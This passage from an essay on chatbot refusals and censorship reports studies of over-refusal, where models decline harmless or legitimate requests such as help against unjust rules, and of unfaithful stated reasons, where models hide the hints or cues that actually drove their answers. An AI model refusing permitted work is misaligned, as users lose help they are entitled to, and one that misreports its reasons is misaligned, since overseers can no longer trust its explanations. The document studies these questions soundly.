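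Researchers disagree about how much such methods can establish. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use probes with controls to look for belief-like representations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle what a model believes unless researchers ground them in its behaviour. Tam's experiment illustrates why behaviour matters. Her probe was highly accurate, but it missed a lean that showed only in the sentences the model wrote after she had removed the partisan component.

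## What it means for a model to refuse

Users complain about the slant of what chatbots write and also about what chatbots won't write. In the leaflet case, the chatbot wrote a leaflet against country A's government but not one against country B's. A request can fail without being refused, so whether this was a political act depends partly on whether the chatbot refused.

### Four ways to end up without a leaflet

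Suppose a user asks a model for a leaflet about last week's election in country B. If the model's training data ended a year ago and it has no search tool, it has no information about the election. If the user also wants 500 printed copies, the model can't supply them. A separate filter might delete a finished leaflet before the user sees it. Or the model might be able to write the leaflet but produce a reply that declines to. The user could see "I can't help with that" in all four cases, but in ordinary use only the last is a refusal. Similarly, a librarian who has never heard of a book, or has lost the key to the cabinet, hasn't refused to lend it.

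Researchers often use "refusal" more broadly. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) counts any reply in which a model declines or fails to carry out an instruction fully, and divides these replies into "cannot" and "should not". "Cannot" covers requests that make no sense or that need a skill, information or means of output the model lacks, while "should not" includes requests where complying would break the law, invade someone's privacy or go against the operator's instructions. The paper defines 16 categories of refusal and labels 8,650 refusals from public post-training data.

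The categories overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory picture might refuse because it can't draw, or because it perhaps shouldn't provide such a picture. When four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27 per cent of cases. Agreement was harder because the examples were deliberately chosen to be varied and unusual. Many of the replies also gave no reason, so annotators had to guess one from the request.

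Models often don't refuse requests they can't fulfil. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible programming requests. The models invented code in 54 per cent of their replies and refused in 31 per cent. Only one of their 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so general caution does not explain the refusals.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified refusals by the grounds given in the reply. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied at least partly in 21 per cent of cases, and a filter blocked another 2 per cent. In the remaining 77 per cent, the model replied without doing what the user asked. Of these replies, 70 per cent appealed to ethics or law, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's rules and 1 per cent claimed inability. Because every request was harmful, claims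 of inability probably make up a larger share of refusals in everyday use.

Li and colleagues separate ethics from rules because a chatbot that calls a request wrong presents the judgement as its own, while one that cites its guidelines places responsibility on the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds in 92 per cent of its refusals. GPT-4o, a much older model, gave no grounds in 92 per cent of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, and those of early 2026 in 4 per cent or fewer.

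The distinction between "cannot" and "should not" may also exist inside models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two kinds of refusal share an internal component and diverge later in processing.

### Refusing as a reply

Philosophers of language count refusing among speech acts, which are things people do by saying something, such as promising, warning or betting. *The pragmatic structure of refusal* counts refusals among "negative second-turn illocutions", or ways of saying no in response to someone else's move. You can't refuse a favour nobody has asked of you. Refusing also presupposes that you could have said yes, and it commits you to not doing what the other person asked.

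The chatbot's reply about country B seems to count as a refusal. It answered a request, and the leaflet against country A suggests that the chatbot could have written one against country B. The chatbot also didn't need special authority to refuse. According to *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, a speaker needs authority only to refuse permission, and the user had asked for a leaflet, not permission.

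It is less clear that a model's refusal commits it to refusing again. If a colleague declines to write a leaflet and then writes it when you ask again a minute later, you assume she has changed her mind. A chatbot may do the same only because it picks its tokens partly at random. At most, its refusal commits it for the rest of that conversation.

A chatbot can also produce the words of a refusal without withholding anything. Li and colleagues found that what models announced often differed from what they did, so they classified each reply by whether it delivered what the user wanted. A reply might begin "I can't write that" and go on to supply five slogans. With a filter it is the other way round, because the user gets nothing although the model has not declined. (Whether withholding text in any of these ways is censorship is a separate question.)

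### Who is saying no

Some philosophers deny that a language model can perform speech acts at all. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann, and Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale, as examples. Most of the debate concerns assertion, and *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) collects the main objections. Critics say that a speaker has to understand the sentence, intend to say something with it, and perhaps keep track of what the listener believes, and that chatbots don't do these things. The objection about intention applies directly to refusing, since someone who refuses a request normally intends not to fulfil it.

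Another objection is that nobody can hold a chatbot to account. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for making bad ones. This requires that listeners track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints it cleans and recalibrates itself, but we still wouldn't say it makes assertions, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots meet the first two conditions but see little reason to think current ones meet the third.

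Refusing depends less on credibility than asserting does, because "I won't write that" is not mainly a claim about the world. But we still expect people to answer for their refusals, and a chatbot with no interests has nothing to lose if its refusal was unreasonable.

Williams and Bayne, however, point out that chatbots do much of what speakers do, such as giving reasons for claims, withdrawing them, and switching between informing, warning and pretending. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part, so Williams and Bayne call what toddlers and chatbots do "proto-assertion". A similar category of proto-refusal seems reasonable, since toddlers say "no!" long before they can justify it.

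*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the reply that, if assertion requires intention by definition, we can say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions" and then ask whether these differ from assertions in any way that matters. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Likewise, a user who asks for a leaflet doesn't get one, whether the chatbot refuses or only quasi-refuses. But the difference would matter to someone who accuses the chatbot of taking sides, because that accusation is about why it said no.

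*Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives the doubters some support. It tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which are odd because asserting something normally presents the speaker as believing it. The models largely recognised the oddity, and they followed a norm of assertion when producing text. But they didn't use that norm when judging other speakers' sentences, and their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule. A model may therefore be able to produce speech acts in the right places without much grasp of what they involve, though larger commercial models might do better on these tests.

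The chatbot may also be speaking for someone else. Williams and Bayne describe Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She makes the request, but her father is responsible for it. They object that usually nobody is responsible for a chatbot's assertions in this way, because nobody decided on the particular sentence. The account often fits refusals better. If an operator has written an instruction forbidding campaign material about country B, the operator has already refused and the chatbot passes the refusal on. If the refusal came from raters' habits and nobody chose a policy on country B, the chatbot is not obviously speaking for anyone.

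### A model trained on views but not on refusals

A model might refuse for a reason in either of two senses. In the weaker sense, something causes the refusal, as too much current causes a fuse to blow. A pacifist who refuses to make weapons has a reason in the stronger sense, because her view about killing leads her to refuse. If models refuse only because they were trained on examples of refusal, their refusals look more like the fuse blowing.

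In the LessWrong post *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, 1a3orn (2025) tested whether a model trained on statements that something is wrong will then refuse to help with it, without being trained on any such refusals. 1a3orn trained a Mistral base model with 12 billion weights to have a Catholic outlook. Ordinary chatbot ethics would have been a poor test, because the web has many examples of chatbots refusing to help with bombs, and a model may learn to refuse from these in pre-training.

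The training used 6,000 pairs of questions and answers. Ordinary subjects such as mathematics and geography made up 45 per cent. Another 45 per cent expressed Catholic beliefs, for example that baptism has real effects on the soul, but contained no refusals. The last 10 per cent were refusals that had nothing to do with morality, in which the model declined to answer gibberish, questions that needed live information, or a question about the capital of Venus. 1a3orn wrote the questions, had another model, DeepSeek V3, write the answers, and read through the refusals to check that none appealed to right and wrong.

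1a3orn then tested the model on about 40 requests that a strict Catholic would refuse, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion, and on 40 unrelated requests. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. In a second version, 1a3orn left out the non-moral refusals. A third version used about 12,000 pairs in the original proportions, but with an invented religion, Gramenism, which worships a god of grass and condemns growing or eating a single crop. Nobody in the pre-training data could have refused anything on Gramenist grounds.

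| Beliefs in the training data | Non-moral refusals included? | Test requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Yes | Contrary to Catholic teaching | 80% |
| Catholic | Yes | Unrelated | 8% |
| Catholic | No | Contrary to Catholic teaching | 17% |
| Gramenist | Yes | Contrary to Gramenist teaching | About 60% |

The model had apparently learned how to refuse from the non-moral examples and what to refuse from the statements of belief. When trained without those examples, it usually complied, often without mentioning any Catholic objection. Sometimes it said that abortion was wrong and then listed the arguments for it. 1a3orn suggests that a model trained to answer every question, however garbled, is imitating an unusually compliant person, and that such a person wouldn't refuse on moral grounds either.

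The Gramenist version is the most informative because the model couldn't have copied a Gramenist's refusals from the web. It declined to help a user plant a lawn with a single type of grass. Some of its failures came from a lack of knowledge. For example, when asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, which Gramenism forbids, it gave one and praised the bread for honouring the unity of one grain. Other test requests were less informative, since a model might decline to explain why Gramenism is "dumb" because it is generally reluctant to insult religions.

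1a3orn calls the results, which come from two small models (an earlier one had 4 billion weights), preliminary. Language models scored the replies, and 1a3orn doesn't consider them very reliable judges, although the scores matched 1a3orn's own impression from reading the replies. With about 40 test requests, each reply shifts the result by about 2.5 percentage points. The link between statements and refusals is the kind of evidence that a dispositional account of belief requires, but the experiment didn't test whether a single internal state produces both.

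The experiment shows that this kind of link can form, but it does not show that such links explain the refusals of commercial chatbots. 1a3orn suspects that many of those refusals are habits with no particular ethical core, since developers train for a mixture of corporate requirements and real moral concerns. Still, the experiment suggests another possible cause of the refusal about country B. If a model's training contained many statements that criticism of that government was dangerous and irresponsible, the model might refuse to write the leaflet even though no rater had ever seen such a leaflet.

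### Refusals that follow the wording

Many refusals look like reactions to certain words. Developers test for them with harmless questions worded to seem harmful, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" or a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which safer models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, with a correlation of 0.89.

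Irrelevant changes in wording also affect how often models refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several older models refused more often when the instructions didn't insist on an answer. When asked whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 74 per cent of the time under the least insistent instructions. A principle about offensive language wouldn't explain this effect.

The form of the training examples may be partly responsible. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on different parts of a refusal. Those trained on the reasons for declining, but not on the sentence that declines, later complied with more harmless requests that look harmful. A model can probably easily associate a word like "kill" with a stock opening such as "I can't assist with that", whereas an explanation has to address what the user wants.

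Pattison and colleagues tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They generated 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule set by an authority such as a government, an employer or a landlord. In the control cases the rule was fair. In the others it was plainly unjust or absurd, the authority had no right to impose it, or there was good reason for an exception. One of these requests came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Across 18 versions of models from seven families, the models failed to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases with a defective rule (14,650 of 19,430 replies). This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer. Even when helping required no dangerous knowledge, the models declined 59.6 per cent of the time.

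The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, since they helped in 24.6 per cent of cases with defective rules and only 4.2 per cent of the controls. The most helpful model, Grok 4, helped with 58 per cent of the defective rules but also with a third of the fair ones.

In more than half of the replies that declined, the model had discussed whether the rule was defective. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the replies found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models' moral reasoning is disconnected from their refusals. That is a little too strong, because a solicitor can think a law unjust and still decline to help a client break it. The classifier also judged that about 70 per cent of the unhelpful replies cited some separate harm, although the researchers suspect that this figure is too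 high.

### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

A chatbot's explanation of a refusal is also generated text shaped by training. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic included hints about the answers in the questions they gave models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases in which it had used one.

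People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. We conclude that asking people for their reasons is an unreliable way to learn them, not that people never act for reasons.

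The Gramenist model's refusal to help with the single-grass lawn is an example in which we know much of the cause. The design of the experiment suggests that the model refused because of what it had learned about Gramenism. But the reason it gave was that complying would mean producing harmful or misleading information. None of the refusals in its training gave that reason, which sounds like something any commercial chatbot would say.

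Li and colleagues found that 70 per cent of refusals appealed to ethics or law. This is good evidence of how models present their refusals to users, but a developer could change that percentage by rewriting the example replies used in training, without changing which requests the model refuses.

A better test is to change one detail of the request and see whether the refusal changes with it. In the leaflet case, the chatbot replied that it couldn't help with material of this kind, but it had just written the same kind of material about country A, so that reason can't be the full explanation. If it kept refusing whenever the name was country B and complying for other countries with similar records, the name would be the better explanation.

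### Developers' talk of conscience

Developers describe refusals in moral language. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude need not give its reasons, but it should not hold back while implying that it is doing its best. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic.

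The document is good evidence of what Anthropic wants. If Claude wrote a deliberately weak leaflet and presented it as its best work, it would violate Anthropic's published standard, and critics could cite the passage. The document also makes it harder for Anthropic to say that Claude's refusals have nothing to do with values.

Calling Claude a conscientious objector doesn't establish that it has a conscience. A conscientious objector refuses because of their own convictions, but a company can ask a system to behave similarly whether or not the system has convictions. Anthropic gives practical reasons for using such terms. It expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because so much of Claude's training text was written by people, and it thinks encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable.

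Anthropic also says in *Claude's new constitution* that it wants to explain to its models why they should behave in certain ways, so that they can apply broad principles to new situations. 1a3orn's experiment gives some reason to think this could work, since statements of belief carried over into refusals the model had never seen. To find out whether they do so in Claude, outsiders would have to test it with requests its training didn't cover.

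## What censorship is, and whether it needs a censor

The chatbot refused the user's request for a leaflet against country B's government. This was suppression in the neutral sense of withholding content, but calling it censorship is an accusation. People who compare chatbots to calculators reject the accusation because they think that censorship requires an aim to suppress and that a model has no aims. Philosophers, historians and legal scholars disagree about whether censorship requires such an aim, and some think it can happen without a censor.

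The history of the word doesn't settle whether censorship needs a censor. According to Kemp's *The Meaning of Censorship*, until well into the nineteenth century "censorship" mainly recalled the censors of ancient Rome, who ran the census and watched over public morals, and it usually did so with approval. The disapproving sense is fairly recent, and people still argue about what it covers.

### Governments, companies and editors

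On the narrow view, only political authorities can censor. Timothy Sandefur's encyclopedia entry *Censorship* (2008) defines censorship as their use of coercion to silence dissent, generally to protect an official orthodoxy. The motive matters because readers can also lose access to a book for other reasons. In UChicago News' *What is the difference between ‘censorship’ and ‘information control’*, a historian of censorship describes how copyright law can keep a book published in the United States out of Australia. Australian readers are no better off than under a ban, but nobody kept the book out because they disliked its ideas.

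On the narrow view, the refusal was censorship if country B's government forced the chatbot's maker to refuse such leaflets, but not if the maker only wanted to protect its sales there. The user would have read the same two sentences in either case.

The philosopher J. P. Messina thinks private parties can censor too. In *Private Censorship* (2024), he first tries defining censorship as intentionally stopping someone from expressing or accessing an idea, or intentionally making it burdensome to do so. This definition is too broad, because it covers a professor who takes marks off students for speaking without raising their hands, and every editor who rejects an article.

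To narrow the definition, Messina considers cases that almost anyone would call censorship. North Korea's government controls nearly all the news its people receive. The United States imprisoned the socialist Charles Schenck for a wartime pamphlet against the draft. In 1933, German students acting independently of the state burned books they considered un-German. More recently, the broadcaster CBS cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from the drama *The Good Fight* and showed viewers a notice that it had censored the content. Messina concludes that censorship is the attempt to suppress content because it is dangerous, because it threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or because it harms the suppressor's material interests.

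On this definition, an editor who drops an article for lack of space isn't censoring it, but one who drops it to keep an advertiser is. Attempting to suppress content is enough, so CBS censored the short even though people can find it elsewhere. The definition also leaves open whether the censor acted wrongly. A company that trains its chatbot not to explain how to make nerve gas is suppressing content it considers dangerous, so Messina would have to call this censorship, though he could add that it is justified. Many people would prefer to say it isn't censorship.

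Messina's distinction between censors and editors can be hard to apply. The historian Robert Darnton found that official censors of the past often behaved like editors, certifying books they admired and keeping bad ones from readers. Messina replies that these officials were doing two jobs, censoring and editing. A rater who trains a chatbot may do both with a single low rating for a leaflet that is clumsily written and seems politically risky.

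### Censorship without a censor

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that the structure of a field, such as journalism or academic life, controls who gets to speak and in what form, and that the better this control works, the less need there is for explicit bans. For example, a young reporter who wants a career soon learns which stories editors like, so nobody has to forbid the others. Robert Post quotes Bourdieu in the introduction to the Getty's *Censorship and Silencing* (1998).

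Judith Butler writes about limits on speech that exist before anyone speaks. To become a speaker, a person has to take on existing rules about what makes sense, and those rules make some things unsayable. Butler suspects that "censorship" is the wrong word for this, because nobody carries it out, and proposes "foreclosure" instead.

These ideas suit language models in one respect. A model trained on few pamphlets against country B's government may write a feeble leaflet without anyone having forbidden a good one. (Butler was describing how human beings become speakers, and a deflationist would say that a model never becomes one.)

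Ruben Zeeman reviews the dispute between the older and newer approaches in *Modalities of censorship in history production* (2026). He quotes Matthew Bunn, who surveyed "New Censorship Theory" in 2015 and thought it mainly challenged the idea of free speech. If institutions and habits shape everything people say, it is unclear what uncensored speech would be.

If the structural view is right, the calculator argument fails at its third premise, because censorship doesn't require an aim. But this is little help to someone who accuses a chatbot of censorship because, as Post observes, the more widespread censorship turns out to be, the weaker the word becomes as a criticism. He also complains that the newer approach blurs the difference between James Joyce's struggle to publish *Ulysses* and a poor client's struggle to be heard by a lawyer. Rae Langton, a contributor to the same volume, argues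 that censorship must be something discrete that people can remedy. Darnton objects that if everything counts as censorship, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Zeeman replies that censorship can be everywhere and still take different forms, so researchers can still study how it works in different settings. That is a good defence of a research programme, but the user who didn't get a leaflet still has to explain why this constraint is objectionable when so many others aren't. On the structural view, calling it censorship doesn't explain why.

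### A description or a verdict

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer offers another explanation of why people disagree about the word. Every library that buys books and every school that sets a syllabus favours some content over the rest. On Schauer's view, as Post summarises it, censorship is the same kind of act as these choices, and people apply the label afterwards to express a conclusion about who should have made the choice. For example, whether someone regards a "decency" condition on American arts grants as censorship depends on whether they want politicians or artists to decide who gets the money.

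This would explain how two people could agree about every step that led to the model refusing the leaflet and still disagree about whether the refusal was censorship. One might think a company is entitled to decide what its product writes, and the other that adult users should decide, and neither would need to know whether the model had aims.

Schauer's account doesn't fit everyone's usage, though, because some people have used "censorship" for suppression they considered legitimate. Post mentions a defence of the decency condition titled "In Praise of Censorship", and wartime governments have openly employed censors to read soldiers' letters.

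### Self-censorship

Researchers sometimes write that language models censor themselves. For example, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) refers to growing evidence of "self-censorship" in most commercial models. Whether the term fits depends on who is restraining whom.

Cook and Heilmann (2010), in *Censorship and two types of self-censorship*, distinguish the censor from the "censee", whose expression the censor restrains. In public self-censorship these are different agents, as when a novelist in a dictatorship leaves out a chapter because of the official censor. In private self-censorship, one agent is both. Their later article, *Two Types of Self-censorship*, describes this as an agent suppressing their own attitudes where a public censor is absent or irrelevant. Cook and Heilmann argue that principles of free speech apply only to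 the public kind. For example, a dinner guest who keeps a cruel remark to herself can't claim that anyone violated her freedom of speech.

In *Self-censorship for democrats*, Matthew Festenstein objects that this classification misses what is politically distinctive about self-censorship. According to Elford's *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?* (2026), Festenstein finds self-censorship objectionable when a problematic power relationship explains the silence. Elford thinks this groups together cases that are bad for different reasons. In his examples, Deborah is an atheist who keeps quiet to avoid her friends' disapproval, while Hercule faces the same pressure until it changes his outlook and he has nothing left to hold back. For Elford, self-censorship must be voluntary, and it is harmful to the extent that someone, like Deborah but unlike Hercule, gives in to other people's judgements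 about acceptable speech without sharing them.

A company that softens its chatbot's answers for fear of a censoring government is engaging in what Cook and Heilmann call public self-censorship. The model itself could self-censor only if it had an attitude of its own to hold back, and a deflationist denies that it has any. Even if it can have attitudes, post-training may act more like the pressure on Hercule, changing what the model is disposed to write without leaving a contrary view in place. A model would resemble Deborah only if researchers found an internal state at odds with its words.

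### What the theories disagree about

These accounts of censorship differ on five main points:

- **The suppressor.** Sandefur requires a political authority and Messina an agent of some kind, while Bourdieu requires neither.
- **Intention.** A copyright rule can keep a book from readers as effectively as a ban. Only someone who drops the requirement of intention could call both censorship.
- **The ground.** A rule about raising hands restricts speech whatever its content. Most definitions require the suppressor to object to the content, and Messina also specifies the kind of objection.
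- **Power over the audience.** A government can often cut people off from other sources. A newspaper usually can't.
- **A wrong.** Some people use "censorship" only where a speaker or listener has a legitimate complaint. Messina separates the two questions.

Power over the audience is especially hard to judge with chatbots. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a published article and a report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, and declined again later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. El Touny therefore lost little, but asks what would happen to someone whose country or employer provided only Copilot.

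This was one user's experience, and it is uncertain why Copilot refused. El Touny writes that the refusal felt like censorship partly because the explanation was so vague. Vagueness makes a refusal harder to challenge, but it can't be what makes the refusal censorship, since CBS told its viewers exactly what it had done. Elford mentions a stricter idea, on which a censor must also claim the authority to disallow the speech it suppresses. Copilot didn't forbid anyone to read or discuss the two publications. On Messina's definition, the answer would depend on whether Microsoft blocked the publications on one of his three grounds.

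### Whose expression is at stake

A refusal could silence the model, the user or the people whose writing the model learned from.

The model is the least likely victim of censorship. If it has no beliefs or intentions, it has nothing to express, and "freeing" it from its restrictions is only a figure of speech. Someone who thinks it has a stance would still have to show that the model loses something by being unable to state that stance.

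The user is a more plausible victim, because the refusal to write the leaflet against country B's government made the user's message harder to spread. But the user can still write the leaflet without help. A ghostwriter who turns down a job hasn't censored the client. A printing firm would come much closer to censorship if it destroyed a finished leaflet.

Chatbot makers have a legal reason to prefer the comparison with a writer. Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay in the newsletter *Reboot*, report that these companies say they produce content rather than host it, to avoid copyright claims. If the companies are right, one that refuses the leaflet is declining to write something itself. Wang and Göksel point out that the same position may make a company liable for what its model writes, which gives it a reason to suppress too much.

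Messina's account of censorship covers audiences as well as speakers, because stopping people from accessing content can also be censorship. If a user asks a chatbot how many people died in a massacre and it declines to answer, someone may have cut the user off from that information.

The speakers in that case may be survivors who published accounts of the massacre. If a developer removes those accounts from the training data so that the model can't repeat them, the developer is suppressing what the survivors wrote. But the accounts are still available elsewhere, and it is doubtful that anyone has a right to have a chatbot repeat their words. The survivors have a stronger complaint if most of their potential readers now rely on chatbots.

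### Definitions for language models

Researchers who measure censorship in chatbots need a definition they can apply to thousands of replies. Their definitions differ, so a reply that counts as censorship in one study may not count in another.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies implement under legal compulsion. This extends the narrow view to governments that make companies suppress content, as modern censorship regimes typically do. Chinese rules from 2023, for example, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and their providers to prevent illegal content.

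The main objection to defining censorship by state compulsion is that the same conduct then counts as censorship in one place and not in another. Under that definition, it is censorship if a Chinese company's chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre because the law requires it, but not if an American company has its chatbot refuse the same question to protect its business in China, without any legal duty. Pan and Xu could reply that state compulsion is different because companies can't opt out and citizens may have no alternative. That is a good reason to study state censorship separately, but not to deny that companies can censor for their own purposes.

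Yadav and colleagues define censorship as refusals tied to suppressing politically sensitive content. Other refusals may come from safety guidelines, ethical concerns or a lack of knowledge. To tell the two apart, the researchers replace a politically charged request with a mild question about whether the model can answer questions on the same topics. If the model refuses even this, they count the refusal as censorship.

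This assumes that political and safety motives can be told apart, but governments that censor often claim to be protecting the public. The Chinese rules prohibit content that endangers national security or undermines social stability, and a developer who trained a model to avoid such content might sincerely call the training a safety measure. A refusal to answer the mild question doesn't reveal a motive either. The model might refuse because a crude filter reacts to a place name, or because its developer wants it to avoid a subject on which it makes mistakes.

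*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "hard" from "soft" censorship. In hard censorship, the system openly refuses or returns an error message or a stock reply. In soft censorship, it answers but omits or plays down something important, such as accusations of genocide in a description of Stalin. The distinction is useful because users know to look elsewhere when they get a refusal, but may not when they get a smooth but incomplete biography. "Hard and soft suppression" would be more neutral, since either can occur without a political motive.

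Noels and colleagues define censorship as deliberate, but add in a footnote that they use the word more loosely and that researchers often can't establish intention. Intention still affects what they count, because they exclude invented answers on the grounds that a provider is unlikely to steer its model into inventing things. Pan and Xu, by contrast, treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, because withholding correct information makes it harder to obtain. If a chatbot invented a false career for a dissident, Pan and Xu could therefore count the answer as censorship, while Noels and colleagues could exclude it.

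Soft censorship is particularly hard to measure because there is no agreed list of what a biography should contain. Noels and colleagues use agreement among models as a substitute. If a large enough share of the models' replies mention that a person contributed to or violated a widely accepted norm, a model that omits this counts as censoring. Suppose the threshold is half of 14 models. If eight repeat a false accusation against a politician, the other six count as censors, but if all 14 omit a true accusation, none does. The method detects departures from what most models write, which can be valuable, but the majority may be wrong or may omit the same information.

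Wang and Göksel reach the broadest conclusion, arguing that all AI alignment is censorship. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or corporations, and alignment as the methods developers use to control a model's output. They describe three layers at which this happens: choosing what to leave out of the training data, post-training, and the instructions and filters added to the finished product. At each layer, someone decides what users may receive, and they think the word "alignment" disguises this exercise of power as a shared human good. They accept that censorship isn't always objectionable.

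Wang and Göksel are right that developers and governments exercise power at all three layers. However, their argument relies on alignment making some outputs more likely and others less likely, as all training does. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so if training raises the probability of one token from 0.2 to 0.8, the others together lose 0.6. By this standard, teaching a model that Paris is the capital of France would censor the claim that Lyon is. Their own definition is narrower, since it requires intentional suppression. It covers a company that trains its model to avoid a subject, but it doesn't obviously cover training a model to do arithmetic or keep to the point.

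They could answer that "alignment" hides political decisions and that the harsher word, "censorship", encourages people to ask who made them. That may be good political advice, but it doesn't distinguish alignment methods that suppress content from those that merely improve answers.

### Six test cases

Six invented cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a model has no information about a strike because its training data doesn't mention it. In the second, a model declines to explain how to make a chemical weapon. In the third, a model declines to answer a history student's question about a massacre of protesters by their own government. In the fourth, it writes a biography of the general responsible but leaves out the massacre. In the fifth, it writes a full answer about the massacre, but a filter replaces the answer with an apology. In the sixth, a newspaper editor turns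 down an article about the massacre.

| Case | Pan and Xu | Messina | Yadav and colleagues | Noels and colleagues | Wang and Göksel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic absent from the training data | Only if state rules made the company exclude it | Only if someone excluded it on one of his three grounds | No | Possibly, if the model says it can't answer or omits what most others mention | Only if the developer intentionally filtered it out |
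| Declined weapon instructions | Only if the state requires the refusal | Yes, if someone suppressed them as dangerous | No, this is a safety refusal | Yes on the general definition, but the study covers only political topics | Yes |
| Declined question about a massacre | Only if the state requires it | Yes, if someone had one of the three grounds | Yes, if political sensitivity caused it | Yes, hard | Yes, if intended |
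| Silent omission | Only if the state requires it | Yes, if someone had one of the three grounds | Outside the definition they use | Yes, soft, if enough other models mention the massacre | Yes, if intended |
| Answer removed by a filter | Only if the state requires it | Yes, if someone had one of the three grounds | Yes, if political sensitivity caused it | Yes, hard | Yes, if intended |
| Editor's selection | Only if the state requires it | Yes if it protects an orthodoxy or an advertiser, no if space is short | By analogy, yes if the reason was political | By analogy, yes if most other papers covered the massacre | Yes, if the newspaper meant to suppress it |

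(A structural theorist could find some censorship in all six, including the choice of an editor who was simply short of space.)

The missing strike is the hardest case to judge from a chatbot's replies, because very different causes can leave the same gap. Perhaps nobody wrote about the strike, a government deleted every post about it, or the developer removed the posts from the collection. If a government deleted the posts, it censored the people who wrote them, and the user sees the result years later through a company that may have withheld nothing. Pan and Xu treat such gaps as an alternative explanation for models' behaviour, though state censorship has contributed to them. Zeeman similarly argues that a gap in a historical archive isn't in itself evidence of censorship, because nobody can keep everything and archivists can't foresee what later generations will ask. Historians have to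 find out how people built the archive, and researchers would have to do the same for a training collection.

In the filter case, the model could clearly answer, because it did. The reason for the removal may still be unclear. If the company set the filter to catch accounts of this massacre, Messina would probably call the company a censor. If the company set it to remove descriptions of gore, and it caught a history lesson by mistake, the company suppressed the lesson unintentionally.

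Most of these definitions require an intention, which gives the calculator argument's third premise some support, but none requires the intention to be the model's. An official can censor a letter with a rubber stamp, even though the stamp has no aims. A deflationist can therefore deny that any language model has ever censored anything and still agree that a government or company used one to censor the user.

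The leaflet case is harder if nobody made a policy about country B. Suppose the refusal came from the preferences of several raters: one found the sample leaflet badly written, another assumed the company wanted caution, and a third feared that such a leaflet would cause unrest. At most, the third was trying to suppress something, and only in the example on the screen. It is hard to identify a censor here using Messina's definition, but Bourdieu's idea of control without explicit prohibition fits quite well. If users then complained and the company kept the refusal to protect its sales in country B, the same refusal would become censorship on Messina's definition, even though the model hadn't changed.

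## Evidence of suppressed political content and where it arises

Political content can be missing from a chatbot's replies because of the text the model trained on, the training itself or a filter in the finished product. Researchers have looked for suppression at each of these points, mostly by comparing sensitive subjects with less sensitive ones. They measure what is missing from the replies and infer a political reason from the comparison, but none of them observed anyone deciding what a model should leave out.

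### Text that censors had already been through

A company in California can train a model on censored text without wanting to please any censor. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt call the effect of such training "censorship bias". To check whether developers were likely to have used such text, they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used for pre-training, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules. They found pages from 325.

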